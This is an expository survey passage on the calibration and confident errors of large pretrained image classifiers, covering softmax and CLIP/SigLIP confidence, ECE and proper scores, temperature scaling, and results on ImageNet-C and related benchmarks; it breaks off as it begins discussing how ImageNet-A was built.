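# Confident errors of large pretrained image models on hard and adversarially filtered images

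## Confidence in image classifiers and how confident errors are measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and picks one class for it from a list, such as "school bus" or "dragonfly". Nearly all classifiers in use today are neural networks, and they also give a number between 0 and 1, which people read as the probability that the answer is right. A confident error is a wrong answer with a high number. These errors matter because people build safeguards that rely on the number. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) describes a medical system that sends low-confidence images to a physician for review. Such a system would not send the physician an image that it misdiagnosed with high confidence.

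The strongest recent classifiers start from large pretrained models, which are networks trained on millions or billions of images before being adapted to a particular task. When an algorithm blurs photographs or adds noise to them, these models' accuracy and confidence fall roughly together. It is less clear whether confidence also falls on sharp photographs that the models misclassify for other reasons, such as an odd camera angle or a misleading background. Many studies of such images report only accuracy, but two models that are both right 40% of the time can differ widely in how well their confidence separates mistakes from correct answers.

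### From raw scores to confidence

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs. Its standard version, from a 2012 competition, has 1,000 classes, about 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images. The classes range from volcanoes and pizza to pairs that few people could tell apart, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers.

For each image, the last layer of the network outputs one real number per class. Researchers call these raw scores logits. The softmax function turns the K logits z₁, …, z_K into K positive numbers that sum to 1:

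$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the largest p is the prediction, and that largest p is the classifier's confidence. (Some newer models can also state a confidence in words, which is a different quantity.)

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all of them doesn't change it. Multiplying the logits changes those differences. With three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 1, the confidence is 0.87, and doubling the logits raises it to 0.98 without changing the prediction or the accuracy. Training for accuracy alone would therefore leave the overall scale of the logits undetermined, and much of what follows depends on who or what sets that scale. The softmax also cannot express "none of these", so a photograph of something absent from the list of classes still gets a total probability of 1, spread over classes that are all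 wrong.

### The families of pretrained model

Pretrained models differ in what they learn from. Supervised ones first train on a very large collection of labelled images, then on ImageNet. Minderer and colleagues tested several of these, including the Vision Transformer (ViT), which uses an architecture first designed for language, and BiT, a scaled-up version of ResNet, an older convolutional design. BiT's largest pretraining set has about 300 million images. ResNeXt-WSL is also supervised, but with weaker labels, as it learned to predict hashtags on billions of social media images.

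Self-supervised models are pretrained without labels. SimCLR, for example, learns to produce similar representations for two altered copies of the same photograph and dissimilar ones for different photographs. The resulting features are not tied to any classes. To get a classifier, researchers either freeze the network and train a single linear layer on its features with labelled examples, called a linear probe, or fine-tune the network by updating all its weights on the labelled examples.

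Image-text models learn from photographs and their captions. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and researchers still routinely tested in 2026. CLIP can classify images zero-shot, meaning without training on the task, by comparing each image with class names that the user supplies. Some fine-tuned versions of CLIP change all the weights. Others use prompt tuning, which leaves most of the model unchanged and learns vectors that serve as better wording for the class names.

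Confidence scores from these model families are not on a common scale. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) needed to average the predictions of an ordinary supervised classifier with those of CLIP. The supervised model tended to give sharply peaked probabilities and CLIP much flatter ones, so a plain confidence-weighted average would have favoured one model regardless of which was better.

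### Where CLIP's confidence comes from

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each outputs a vector. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the encoders together on 400 million image-caption pairs, in batches of 32,768. Within each batch, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors) of each true pair and lowers it for every other pairing. To classify a photograph zero-shot, the user turns each class name into a short caption such as "A photo of a dragonfly." CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the photograph and each caption, multiplies it by a scale factor, and applies the softmax.

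The model learns the scale factor during training, starting from about 14. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable. In *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) write the logit for the released models as 100 times the cosine similarity.

Cosine similarities can differ by at most 2, and in practice the gaps between rival captions are small, so the confidence depends largely on this multiplier. If the right caption has a similarity of 0.30 and its only rival 0.27, multiplying by 100 makes the difference 3, which gives odds of about 20 to 1 and a confidence of 0.95. Without the multiplier, the confidence is 0.507. Li and colleagues plotted unscaled confidence on several datasets and found it almost indistinguishable from an even spread over the classes, even where CLIP was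 right. A reported "CLIP confidence" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale used to compute it.

CLIP's confidence also depends on the number of names on the list. Take a photograph whose best caption has a similarity of 0.30 while all the others have 0.20. CLIP's confidence is 0.957 with 1,000 names and 0.991 with 200, because fewer other captions add to the denominator. *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (2026), an audit of how such models value museum objects, describes the same dependence on both temperature and the number of candidate prompts. Several of the hard test sets use only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a confidence of 0.9 on one of those is a weaker signal than 0.9 on the full list.

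The wording of captions can limit a model's confidence. Radford and colleagues point out that ImageNet has one class for the crane that flies and another for the crane on a building site. If the captions use the bare word for both classes, the two get identical text vectors and identical logits, so neither can exceed 0.5 however clear the photograph. They give "boxer" as a similar case, since it is a breed of dog in one dataset but a text encoder without context could just as plausibly treat it as an athlete. Using the template "A photo of a …" instead of bare names raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5. Any change of caption also changes the similarities between images and captions, and therefore the confidence.

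### Why SigLIP's scores need conversion

SigLIP, which Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, introduced at Google DeepMind, looks much like CLIP but learns from a different question. CLIP's training asks which of the captions in the batch belongs to an image. SigLIP's training asks of each image and caption separately whether they belong together. The score for a pair with cosine similarity s is

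$$\sigma(t\,s + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(t s + b)}}$$

where t is a learned scale and b a learned bias. At the start of training t is 10 and b is −10, so an unrelated pair with s = 0 scores about 0.00005. That is roughly the rate of true pairs in a batch of 32,000, where each image has one matching caption and tens of thousands of wrong ones.

Sigmoid scores do not sum to 1 over a list of classes. Several names may fit one photograph and all score high, or all may score low, so the largest score is not a confidence in the sense used for other classifiers. *BiCLIP* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to apply the softmax to the values ts + b at test time instead of the sigmoid. The bias cancels because it is the same for every class, and the result has the same form as CLIP's confidence. The conversion can change the scores greatly. If a list has two names with sigmoid scores of 0.02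 and 0.001, the model has rated both as unlikely matches, yet the softmax gives them 0.95 and 0.05.

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, compared CLIP and SigLIP using a method that adds up class probabilities until they reach a threshold. The sum had no meaning for SigLIP's own scores, and the method returned nearly useless answers, so Sharma and Dutta converted the scores first.

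It is not settled whether sigmoid training produces better confidence scores. *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* suggests that it might, because each score is independent of the other labels on the list, and proposes the comparison as future work. *Language as a Label* (2025), a small study of everyday human postures, found the opposite on a fixed list. SigLIP's scores were flatter than those of CLIP-type models, and a single correction factor matched them less closely to accuracy. The two positions are compatible because only the raw sigmoid scores are independent of the list, and converting them to a softmax removes that independence.

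### Calibration, ECE and the signed gap

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence means what it appears to mean. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Formally, for every value c,

$$P(\text{prediction correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

This is called top-label calibration because it concerns only the class the model picked. A stricter version also requires the probabilities for all the other classes to be calibrated, but few studies of hard images measure this.

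No finite test set has enough images at each exact value of c, so researchers group predictions with similar confidence into M bins and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

where n is the number of images, |B_m| the number in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and the mean confidence within the bin. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made this the customary measure, with 15 bins of equal width. Levine and colleagues use 10. Minderer and colleagues use 100, with boundaries that put the same number of images in each.

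ECE takes absolute values, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The signed gap is the mean confidence on a set of images minus the accuracy on that set, so it is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. Its absolute value never exceeds the ECE. The two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction. When some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, their errors offset each other in the signed gap, making its absolute value smaller than the ECE.

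The number of bins is not a harmless detail. Minderer and colleagues describe two biases in the estimate. Coarse bins hide errors that cancel within them and push ECE down. Small bins push it up, because the measured accuracy of a handful of images differs from the true accuracy by chance and the absolute value counts every such difference as miscalibration. For the squared version of ECE they derive the size of this second bias in a bin of n_i images:

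$$\frac{1}{n_i}\bigl(\text{Var}[A] + \text{Var}[C] - 2\,\text{Cov}[C, A]\bigr)$$

Here C is the confidence and A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Var[A] is largest when the model is right half the time, so the bias depends on accuracy. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model classifies 10,000 images and these are split into 100 bins of 100, chance alone puts the measured accuracy off by about 4 percentage points on average in a bin where half the answers are right, and by less than 2 in a bin where 95% are right. The effect is large enough to reverse conclusions. Among BiT models on ImageNet, more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

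This complicates comparisons between easy and hard test sets, because accuracy differs between them. If ECE rises from a set with 85% accuracy to one with 50%, part of the rise may be an artefact. Minderer and colleagues recommend reading ECE together with accuracy. The signed gap needs no bins and avoids the problem, but overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel each other out in it.

### Scores that need no bins

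Two older measures judge each prediction singly. Negative log-likelihood is the average of −log p(true class) over the test images, and it is also the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_{ik} - y_{ik}\bigr)^2$$

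with y equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. They treat a confident error differently. The Brier score of a single image cannot exceed 2, whereas the log-likelihood penalty has no ceiling: it is 4.6 if the true class got a probability of 0.01 and 9.2 if it got 0.0001. A few extreme mistakes can dominate the average.

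The Brier score and negative log-likelihood both reward accuracy as well as calibration. Across the models that Minderer and colleagues tested, both measures tracked the error rate so closely that they subtracted the part predicted by accuracy and plotted the remainder. A model with a worse Brier score on a hard test set may therefore just be getting more answers wrong.

### Temperature scaling, and the claim that modern networks are overconfident

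Temperature scaling corrects the scale of the logits after training by dividing every logit by a single number T before the softmax. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Guo and colleagues choose the T that minimises negative log-likelihood on held-out labelled images, which in practice brings average confidence close to accuracy. On ImageNet, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 152-layer ResNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. The method assumes that the held-out images come from the same distribution as the test images, which is not true under distribution shift.

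The same paper is the source of the claim, still repeated, that modern neural networks are overconfident. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small network designed in the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet. Deeper and wider networks had higher ECE, as did those with less regularisation (penalties that keep a network's weights small). Guo and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to how training lowers the loss. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can lower the loss further only by raising the network's confidence on them. The higher confidence carries over to test images, some of which the network gets wrong. In one run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test likelihood got worse.

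This finding has held up for the convolutional networks of 2017, but not for accurate networks in general. A survey by Wang (2023), *Calibration in Deep Learning*, still describes deep models as primarily overconfident. However, Minderer and colleagues measured 180 models from 16 families and found that the more recent ViT, BiT and MLP-Mixer models were both more accurate and better calibrated on ImageNet than the networks Guo and colleagues had studied. Zero-shot CLIP was also well calibrated for its accuracy, while one family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was clearly underconfident. The amount of pretraining data did not explain the improvement. For the smallest BiT model, increasing the pretraining set from 1.3 million to 300 million images raised accuracy, but the ECE after temperature scaling stayed at 0.0185.

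CLIP's calibration depends on the training run. Levine and colleagues tested open reproductions of CLIP on three ordinary datasets. Versions with a vision transformer and at least 400 million training pairs had average ECEs between 3% and 7%, while two small versions trained on 12 and 15 million pairs had average ECEs near 27%. A single temperature per model, fitted once on ImageNet, also worked on the other datasets and with other captions. It reduced one large model's ECE from 6.7% to 1.4% and one small model's from 26.7% to 7.6%. The best temperatures for the two models they plotted were around 1.35 and 1.55, so the raw confidence was somewhat too high. Prompt tuning can improve or worsen calibration. In *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (2024), zero-shot CLIP had an ECE of 8.4% on satellite images, while one tuned version had 1.3% and another had 10.8%. Apart from the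 satellite images, these tests are fairly easy, and none of the images were selected for difficulty.

### Ranking and the response-rate curve

Calibration measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but for many uses it is enough that wrong answers get lower confidence than correct ones. In selective prediction, a model answers only where its confidence is high and abstains on the rest, which may go to a person. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) measure how well this works with a curve of accuracy against response rate. They sort the test images by confidence, record the model's accuracy on the top 10%, and repeat this at other rates up to 100%, where the figure is the ordinary accuracy. The area under the curve summarizes the result. The curve starts high and falls if confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, and it is flat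 if confidence carries no information about which answers are correct.

Higher accuracy can outweigh better calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT models on ImageNet, one with an error rate 8 points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower, and assigned penalties to mistakes and abstentions. The more accurate model had a lower penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%.

### What a confident error is, and three things it is not

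Low accuracy, poor calibration and poor ranking can each occur without the others, and none of them is the same as making many confident errors. For example, three models could each classify 400 of 1,000 images correctly but differ in calibration, ranking or the number of confident errors.

| Model | Confidence | Signed gap | ECE | Wrong answers above 0.8 | Accuracy on the most confident 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
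| A | 0.9 on every image | 0.50 | 0.50 | 600 | 40% |
| B | 0.4 on every image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| C | 0.9 on the 400 it gets right, 0.7 on the 600 it gets wrong | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0 | 100% |

Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding errors because it is 0.4 on every answer. A threshold of 0.4 accepts all 600 mistakes, and any higher threshold rejects every answer. Model C scores poorly on the usual measures. Its mean confidence is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.78, which is 0.38 above its accuracy. Its ECE is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.46, which is larger because ECE adds the model's underconfidence on correct answers to its overconfidence on wrong ones instead of letting them cancel. Yet a threshold of 0.8 removes every error and keeps every correct answer. The area under Model C's response-rate curve is 0.77, against 0.40 for A and B.

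Proper scores do not settle which of the two is better. Measured by the squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), B averages 0.24 and C averages 0.30, so B scores better. But someone with a few labelled images could replace C's 0.9 with 1 and its 0.7 with 0 and have a perfect error detector. B gives every image the same confidence, so changing that value cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

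C's good result depends on knowing to set the threshold at 0.8. At 0.6, which might have been quite safe on easier images, C makes 600 confident errors, as many as A. A count of confident errors always depends on the threshold, so it is hard to interpret if the threshold isn't given.

Even a well-calibrated model makes confident errors. Among 1,000 predictions with a confidence of 0.95, a perfectly calibrated model gets about 50 wrong. If those errors are scattered at random, little can be done about them, but if they all involve the same kind of object against the same kind of background, the model has a systematic fault that an average measure of calibration does not reveal. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) searches for such faults after applying temperature scaling to every classifier, so that the errors it finds are not merely the result of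 poor calibration.

### The kinds of shift

All of these measures can change under distribution shift, when the test images differ from the training images. Synthetic corruption adds noise, blur, weather effects or compression to ordinary photographs at set severities, as in the benchmark ImageNet-C. Hard shifts use unaltered or realistic images that models misclassify for reasons other than image quality. Adversarial filtering produces one kind of hard shift by keeping only the photographs that a chosen model gets wrong, as in ImageNet-A. Another kind comes from misleading backgrounds. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises cows largely by the green pasture around them, a spurious cue that fails when the cow is elsewhere. Misleading textures put the surface of one object on the shape of another. Unusual viewpoints show familiar objects from angles that photographers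 seldom choose, as in ObjectNet. Subpopulation shift changes which members of a class appear, as when a model that learned "waterbird" mostly from birds on water has to label waterbirds on land.

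## Synthetic corruptions and the meaning of graceful degradation

Synthetic corruptions are the easiest kind of shift to study because the experimenter sets their strength and already knows the right label for every image. Much of the evidence that large pretrained models' confidence stays in line with their accuracy comes from ImageNet-C, a test set of synthetically corrupted images.

### How ImageNet-C is made

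Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of algorithmically generated corruption to the ImageNet validation images. The types fall into four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type comes in five severities, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. They added random variation where possible, so no two images have the same fog. They saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with added noise is also slightly compressed. They discourage training on these corruptions and supply four further types for tuning. Some later studies test on one or more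 of the extra types, which is probably why their totals are 16 or 19.

Every corrupted image keeps the label of its original and can be compared with it. If a model classifies the clean photograph correctly but gets the foggy copy wrong, the fog caused the error, not an odd object or a doubtful label. Natural photographs seldom allow such a controlled comparison.

Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so the same severity number doesn't mean the same difficulty for both. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) adds six simulated sensor faults to four of the ImageNet-C corruption types and tunes their severities with measures of image similarity. At severity 5, the sensor faults were still often harsher than the ImageNet-C corruptions.

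An average over corruption types can therefore hide large differences between them. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) tests a method that returns a set of plausible classes for each image, using a threshold fitted on clean images. At severity 5, the set contained the true class for 75% of images with altered brightness but only 5% of those with altered contrast. Under the contrast corruption, 76% of images got an empty set because no class passed the threshold, so the model's scores had clearly dropped. The other 24% got at least one class, but most of these sets were wrong, since only 5% of all the contrast-altered images had the true class in their set.

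### Two conditions, one on accuracy and one on confidence

Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied the usual measure of robustness to corruption. For each type c, they add up a model's error rates E over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, the first convolutional network to win the ImageNet competition:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

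The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error (mCE). A second version, the relative mCE, first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures only how much corruption raises the error. A network can do better than AlexNet on one measure and worse on the other. A 50-layer ResNet has an mCE of 76.7%, meaning that it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. Its relative mCE is 105.0%, so its error rate rises slightly more than AlexNet's does, though from a lower starting point. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe a classifier that loses little accuracy as "degrading more gracefully" than a rival, even if the rival makes fewer errors overall.

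This concerns only accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich did not measure confidence on ImageNet-C, and they decided against using class probabilities for a companion benchmark because models differ in calibration. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues accept that accuracy will fall as images get worse, but they want the model's uncertainty to rise at the same time so that users can take it into account.

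Graceful degradation, as people usually mean it, combines the two. Let acc(s) and conf(s) be a model's accuracy and mean confidence at severity s, with s = 0 for clean images. The conditions are:

1. Accuracy falls slowly, so acc(0) − acc(s) stays small as s grows.
2. Confidence falls by about as much as accuracy does, so conf(0) − conf(s) ≈ acc(0) − acc(s), and the signed gap stays where it was on clean images.

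Suppose two models both start at 80% accuracy with a mean confidence of 0.80. At severity 5, the first model's accuracy has fallen to 70% but its mean confidence is still 0.80, so its signed gap has grown from 0 to 0.10. It meets the first condition but not the second. The second model's accuracy has fallen to 20% and its mean confidence to 0.20, so it meets only the second condition. It is nearly useless as a classifier, but a user could tell that from its low confidence. The first model makes far fewer mistakes, but its mean confidence doesn't show that they have become more common.

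In real models too, corruption can harm discrimination (how well a model tells the classes apart) and calibration to different degrees. *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of encoders for medical images, found a correlation of only 0.63 between the two losses over 43 combinations of encoder and dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, two medical encoders, MedGemma and MedSigLIP, still separated the classes well while their ECE rose by 0.113 and 0.094. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a related failure in models for satellite images. The internal features of encoders pretrained on satellite data changed much less under corruption than those of encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs. But the satellite encoders' confidence hardly responded to the changes that did occur, and they made more overconfident errors.

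The second condition is easy to misjudge from ECE at a single severity. Suppose a model is underconfident on clean images, with a signed gap of −0.10. If corruption lowers its accuracy by 0.40 and its confidence by only 0.30, the gap becomes zero and the model looks perfectly calibrated. But its confidence has still fallen too slowly, and a somewhat stronger corruption would make it overconfident. Several of the more surprising results on ImageNet-C seem to come from this effect.

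### What was known before the large pretrained models

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of confidence under corruption. For ImageNet, they trained a 50-layer ResNet on that dataset alone and tested it on 16 corruption types at five intensities. They kept the architecture fixed and compared ways of getting probabilities from it. The simplest were the ordinary softmax and temperature scaling fitted on clean images. Dropout switches off random parts of the network at test time and averages many predictions. Their ensemble averaged the predictions of ten separately trained networks. They also tried Bayesian methods, which learn a distribution over the weights instead of a single value for each. Applying these methods to the whole network looked good on small images but was hard to get working on ImageNet, so there they applied them only to the last layer.

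Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption grew, whatever the method. The amounts differed a lot, as these figures for the 80 corrupted versions of ImageNet show:

| Method | Median ECE | Upper-quartile ECE | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| Dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |

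Temperature scaling did well on clean and mildly corrupted images but did worse as the corruption intensified. Because the fitted temperature is the same for every image, confidence falls only as far as the logits themselves flatten. Temperature scaling still beat the ordinary softmax in this test, but ensembles and dropout did better.

Ensembles did best on nearly every measure, probably because separately trained networks agree on clear photographs but disagree on corrupted ones, and averaging predictions that disagree lowers the confidence. Size does not seem to explain the advantage, since doubling the width of a single network brought no such benefit on small images. Five networks gave most of the improvement. The ensemble comes fairly close to meeting the confidence condition without meeting the accuracy condition, since its ECE was 0.032 or less on half of the corrupted sets while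 accuracy kept falling. Dropout had less than half the ECE of the ordinary softmax but a slightly worse Brier score, so its probabilities were better calibrated but no better overall as predictions.

Many readers concluded from this work that calibration on clean images is a poor predictor of calibration under shift. That conclusion rests on a comparison of methods applied to one architecture, with no large-scale pretraining.

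### Large models on ImageNet-C

Minderer and colleagues compared architectures and training schemes instead, and their results were more hopeful. They evaluated 180 models on 79 datasets: ImageNet, the 75 corrupted sets and three sets of natural images. To avoid testing recalibration on the images used to fit it, they fitted temperatures on 10,000 validation images and tested on the other 40,000, also excluding corrupted copies of the first 10,000.

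On clean images, larger models in a family were usually more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. In one pair of ViT models, the larger had an error rate of 11.8%, compared with 19.4% for the smaller, but its ECE was 0.017 rather than 0.010. The ResNeXt-WSL family was an exception, as its larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated. Under corruption, the ECE of larger models grew more slowly in most families, and at high severities they were better calibrated than smaller models. This was clearest after temperature scaling.

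ViT and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses convolutions, lost calibration more slowly than the other families did, with or without temperature scaling. In the leading families, ECE also changed much less than the error rate did. Minderer and colleagues conclude that for some of these models the loss of accuracy is probably the bigger practical problem. The second condition therefore comes closer to holding than the first.

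The huge pretraining sets may not explain this, since 300 times more pretraining data left the smallest BiT model's clean-image calibration unchanged. A larger BiT model had ECEs of 0.027, 0.031 and 0.024 after pretraining on three datasets of increasing size, with no steady trend. When Minderer and colleagues varied the number of images and the number of training steps separately, more images had little consistent effect on calibration, while longer training made models more accurate and slightly worse calibrated. They suspect that architecture matters more. These experiments measured calibration only on clean images, so they leave open whether more pretraining data improves calibration under corruption.

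The models were still somewhat overconfident. Minderer and colleagues calculated the best temperature for each dataset, and most models needed a value slightly above 1 on clean images and a higher one as severity increased. Their confidence fell, but by less than their accuracy.

The EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family seemed to be an exception, with a lower ECE on badly corrupted images than on clean ones. It is underconfident on clean images, so the usual drift towards overconfidence brings its confidence closer to its accuracy. After temperature scaling on clean images, the effect vanished and ECE rose with severity, as it did for the other models. Minderer and colleagues trace the underconfidence to label smoothing, a training method that moves a little of the target probability from the true class to all the others. When they trained one network with different amounts of smoothing, each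 amount appeared best calibrated at a different severity. After temperature scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity.

### From corruptions to natural images

The three natural test sets contain quite different images. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 new photographs, collected by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible. ImageNet-R has 30,000 drawings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 classes. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong, also from 200 classes. For the last two sets, Minderer and colleagues kept only the logits of the 200 relevant classes before applying the softmax, so the earlier caution about short class lists applies.

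The ordering of the models largely stayed the same. If no other model was both more accurate and better calibrated than a given model on ImageNet, the same was generally true on the natural sets. Calibration error (ECE) also rose with the error rate across model variants and datasets, and for some families a simple power law, ECE = a × errorᵏ, fitted well. Part of that link is expected, because anything that adds noise to the scores will harm both accuracy and calibration.

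Minderer and colleagues write that, given these results, one can "reasonably hope" that good calibration on ordinary images and anticipated shifts will generally carry over to unanticipated shifts. But their results are mostly about how models rank against each other in calibration. A model can remain the best of the 180 on a new kind of image and still be badly overconfident, and the power laws predict that ECE rises with the error rate. Of the three natural sets, only ImageNet-A consists of photographs selected because a model failed on them.

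Later results also weaken the finding about architecture. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) compares ViT with ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, and finds the supervised ConvNeXt better calibrated. It also finds that CLIP models are overconfident on both ImageNet and ImageNet-R, while the supervised models are slightly underconfident. The pattern seen in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent has become common among newer networks. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found several that are underconfident on clean images and whose ECE falls as corruption increases.

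### The newest results and the shifts they leave out

ImageNet-C may hardly count as a shift any more for models trained on images from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched a web-scale training set and easily found blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C, so a model that copes with blur may have seen a lot of it in training. They therefore designed six distortions that are rare online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers, and tested 58 models on a simplified task with 16 classes. One very large ViT, pretrained on image-caption pairs, scored 99.8% on clean images, 45.2% on mosaics and 24.6% on stickers. Fine-tuning on the same distortions raised the last two scores to 80.6% and 67.4%, so the distorted images still contained usable information. These results show that the first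 condition, on accuracy, can fail on unfamiliar corruptions, but the study did not test the second, on calibration.

Work on repairing confidence has continued to rely on the older corruptions. In November 2026, Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, proposed a correction that reacts to each image. It needs no retraining of the network. For an image x, the method computes D(x), a distance between the network's internal features for x and the average features of the training images, adjusted for how much those features normally vary. A small extra network g, built so that its output can never fall as D rises, turns the distance into a trust weight:

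$$\mathcal{T}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,g(D(x))}}$$

TrustMix uses the weight, which lies between 0 and 1, to blend the network's rescaled logits with a fallback. By default, the fallback is a broad distribution centred on the average logits from the training data. As D grows, the blend moves towards the fallback. Uncertainty in the blended logits shrinks them before the softmax, which usually lowers the confidence.

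Ziomek and colleagues fit all of this on clean validation images. This can work because some clean images are more unusual than others, and the method can use them to estimate how quickly trust should fall as images become more unusual. Removing the most unusual validation images usually hurt results on corrupted images more than removing the same number at random.

They call this behaviour graceful degradation, but they mean something narrower than the two conditions above, namely that predictions approach the chosen fallback as images get stranger. Accuracy may still collapse, and confidence may fall too far or not far enough. On ImageNet they tested two networks on clean images and at severity 5:

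| Network | Correction | ECE, clean | ECE, severity 5 | Negative log-likelihood, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 0.058 | 0.028 | 3.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | Temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.101 | 3.27 |
| ViT-B/16 | TrustMix | 0.018 | 0.021 | 3.28 |
| ResNet-152 | None | 0.132 | 0.040 | 3.49 |
| ResNet-152 | Temperature scaling | 0.035 | 0.183 | 3.61 |
| ResNet-152 | TrustMix | 0.017 | 0.069 | 3.67 |

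ResNet-152 had a lower ECE at corruption severity 5 without correction (0.040) than with TrustMix (0.069). This contradicts Ziomek and colleagues' conclusion that TrustMix had the lowest ECE under corruption, or tied for it, in every setting. For the ViT, the difference between TrustMix and the uncorrected network was within the margin of error. TrustMix does keep ECE fairly low on both clean and corrupted images, which neither alternative does. It did not improve the likelihood on corrupted images for either network.

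The uncorrected networks behave as underconfident ones would. Their ECE is lower on badly corrupted images than on clean ones, and temperature scaling, which would have to sharpen their predictions to fix calibration on clean images, makes it much worse on corrupted ones. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling instead reduced the ECE of a network that Ziomek and colleagues trained themselves from 0.288 to 0.225 at severity 5. Whether temperature scaling helps or harms under corruption therefore probably depends on whether the network starts out overconfident or underconfident. The 2019 ResNet, which it helped, fits this explanation.

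Both ImageNet networks in this test were trained on the ordinary ImageNet training set, without large-scale pretraining. The shifted images were all corrupted photographs, each with one randomly chosen corruption at the highest severity. The image-classification tests did not include ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A, nor did they cover unusual viewpoints, misleading backgrounds or rare subpopulations. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026), which presents another recent method, likewise uses corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to support its claim of reliable confidence on shifted images. Its method had a lower ECE than most competitors at every corruption level.

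The omission matters for TrustMix because the method lowers confidence only if an image's features lie far from those of the training images. Heavy noise or blur tends to move them that far. The features of a sharp photograph of a cow on a beach may stay close, since the training set has plenty of cows and beaches, and the method would then leave a confident error largely unchanged.

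## How ImageNet-A was built and what filtering does to a calibration score

ImageNet-A is a natural place to look for confident errors on clear images because its photographs are sharp and unaltered. But Hendrycks and colleagues chose images that a model had misclassified, and this affects any calibration score on the set, regardless of what the images show.

### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

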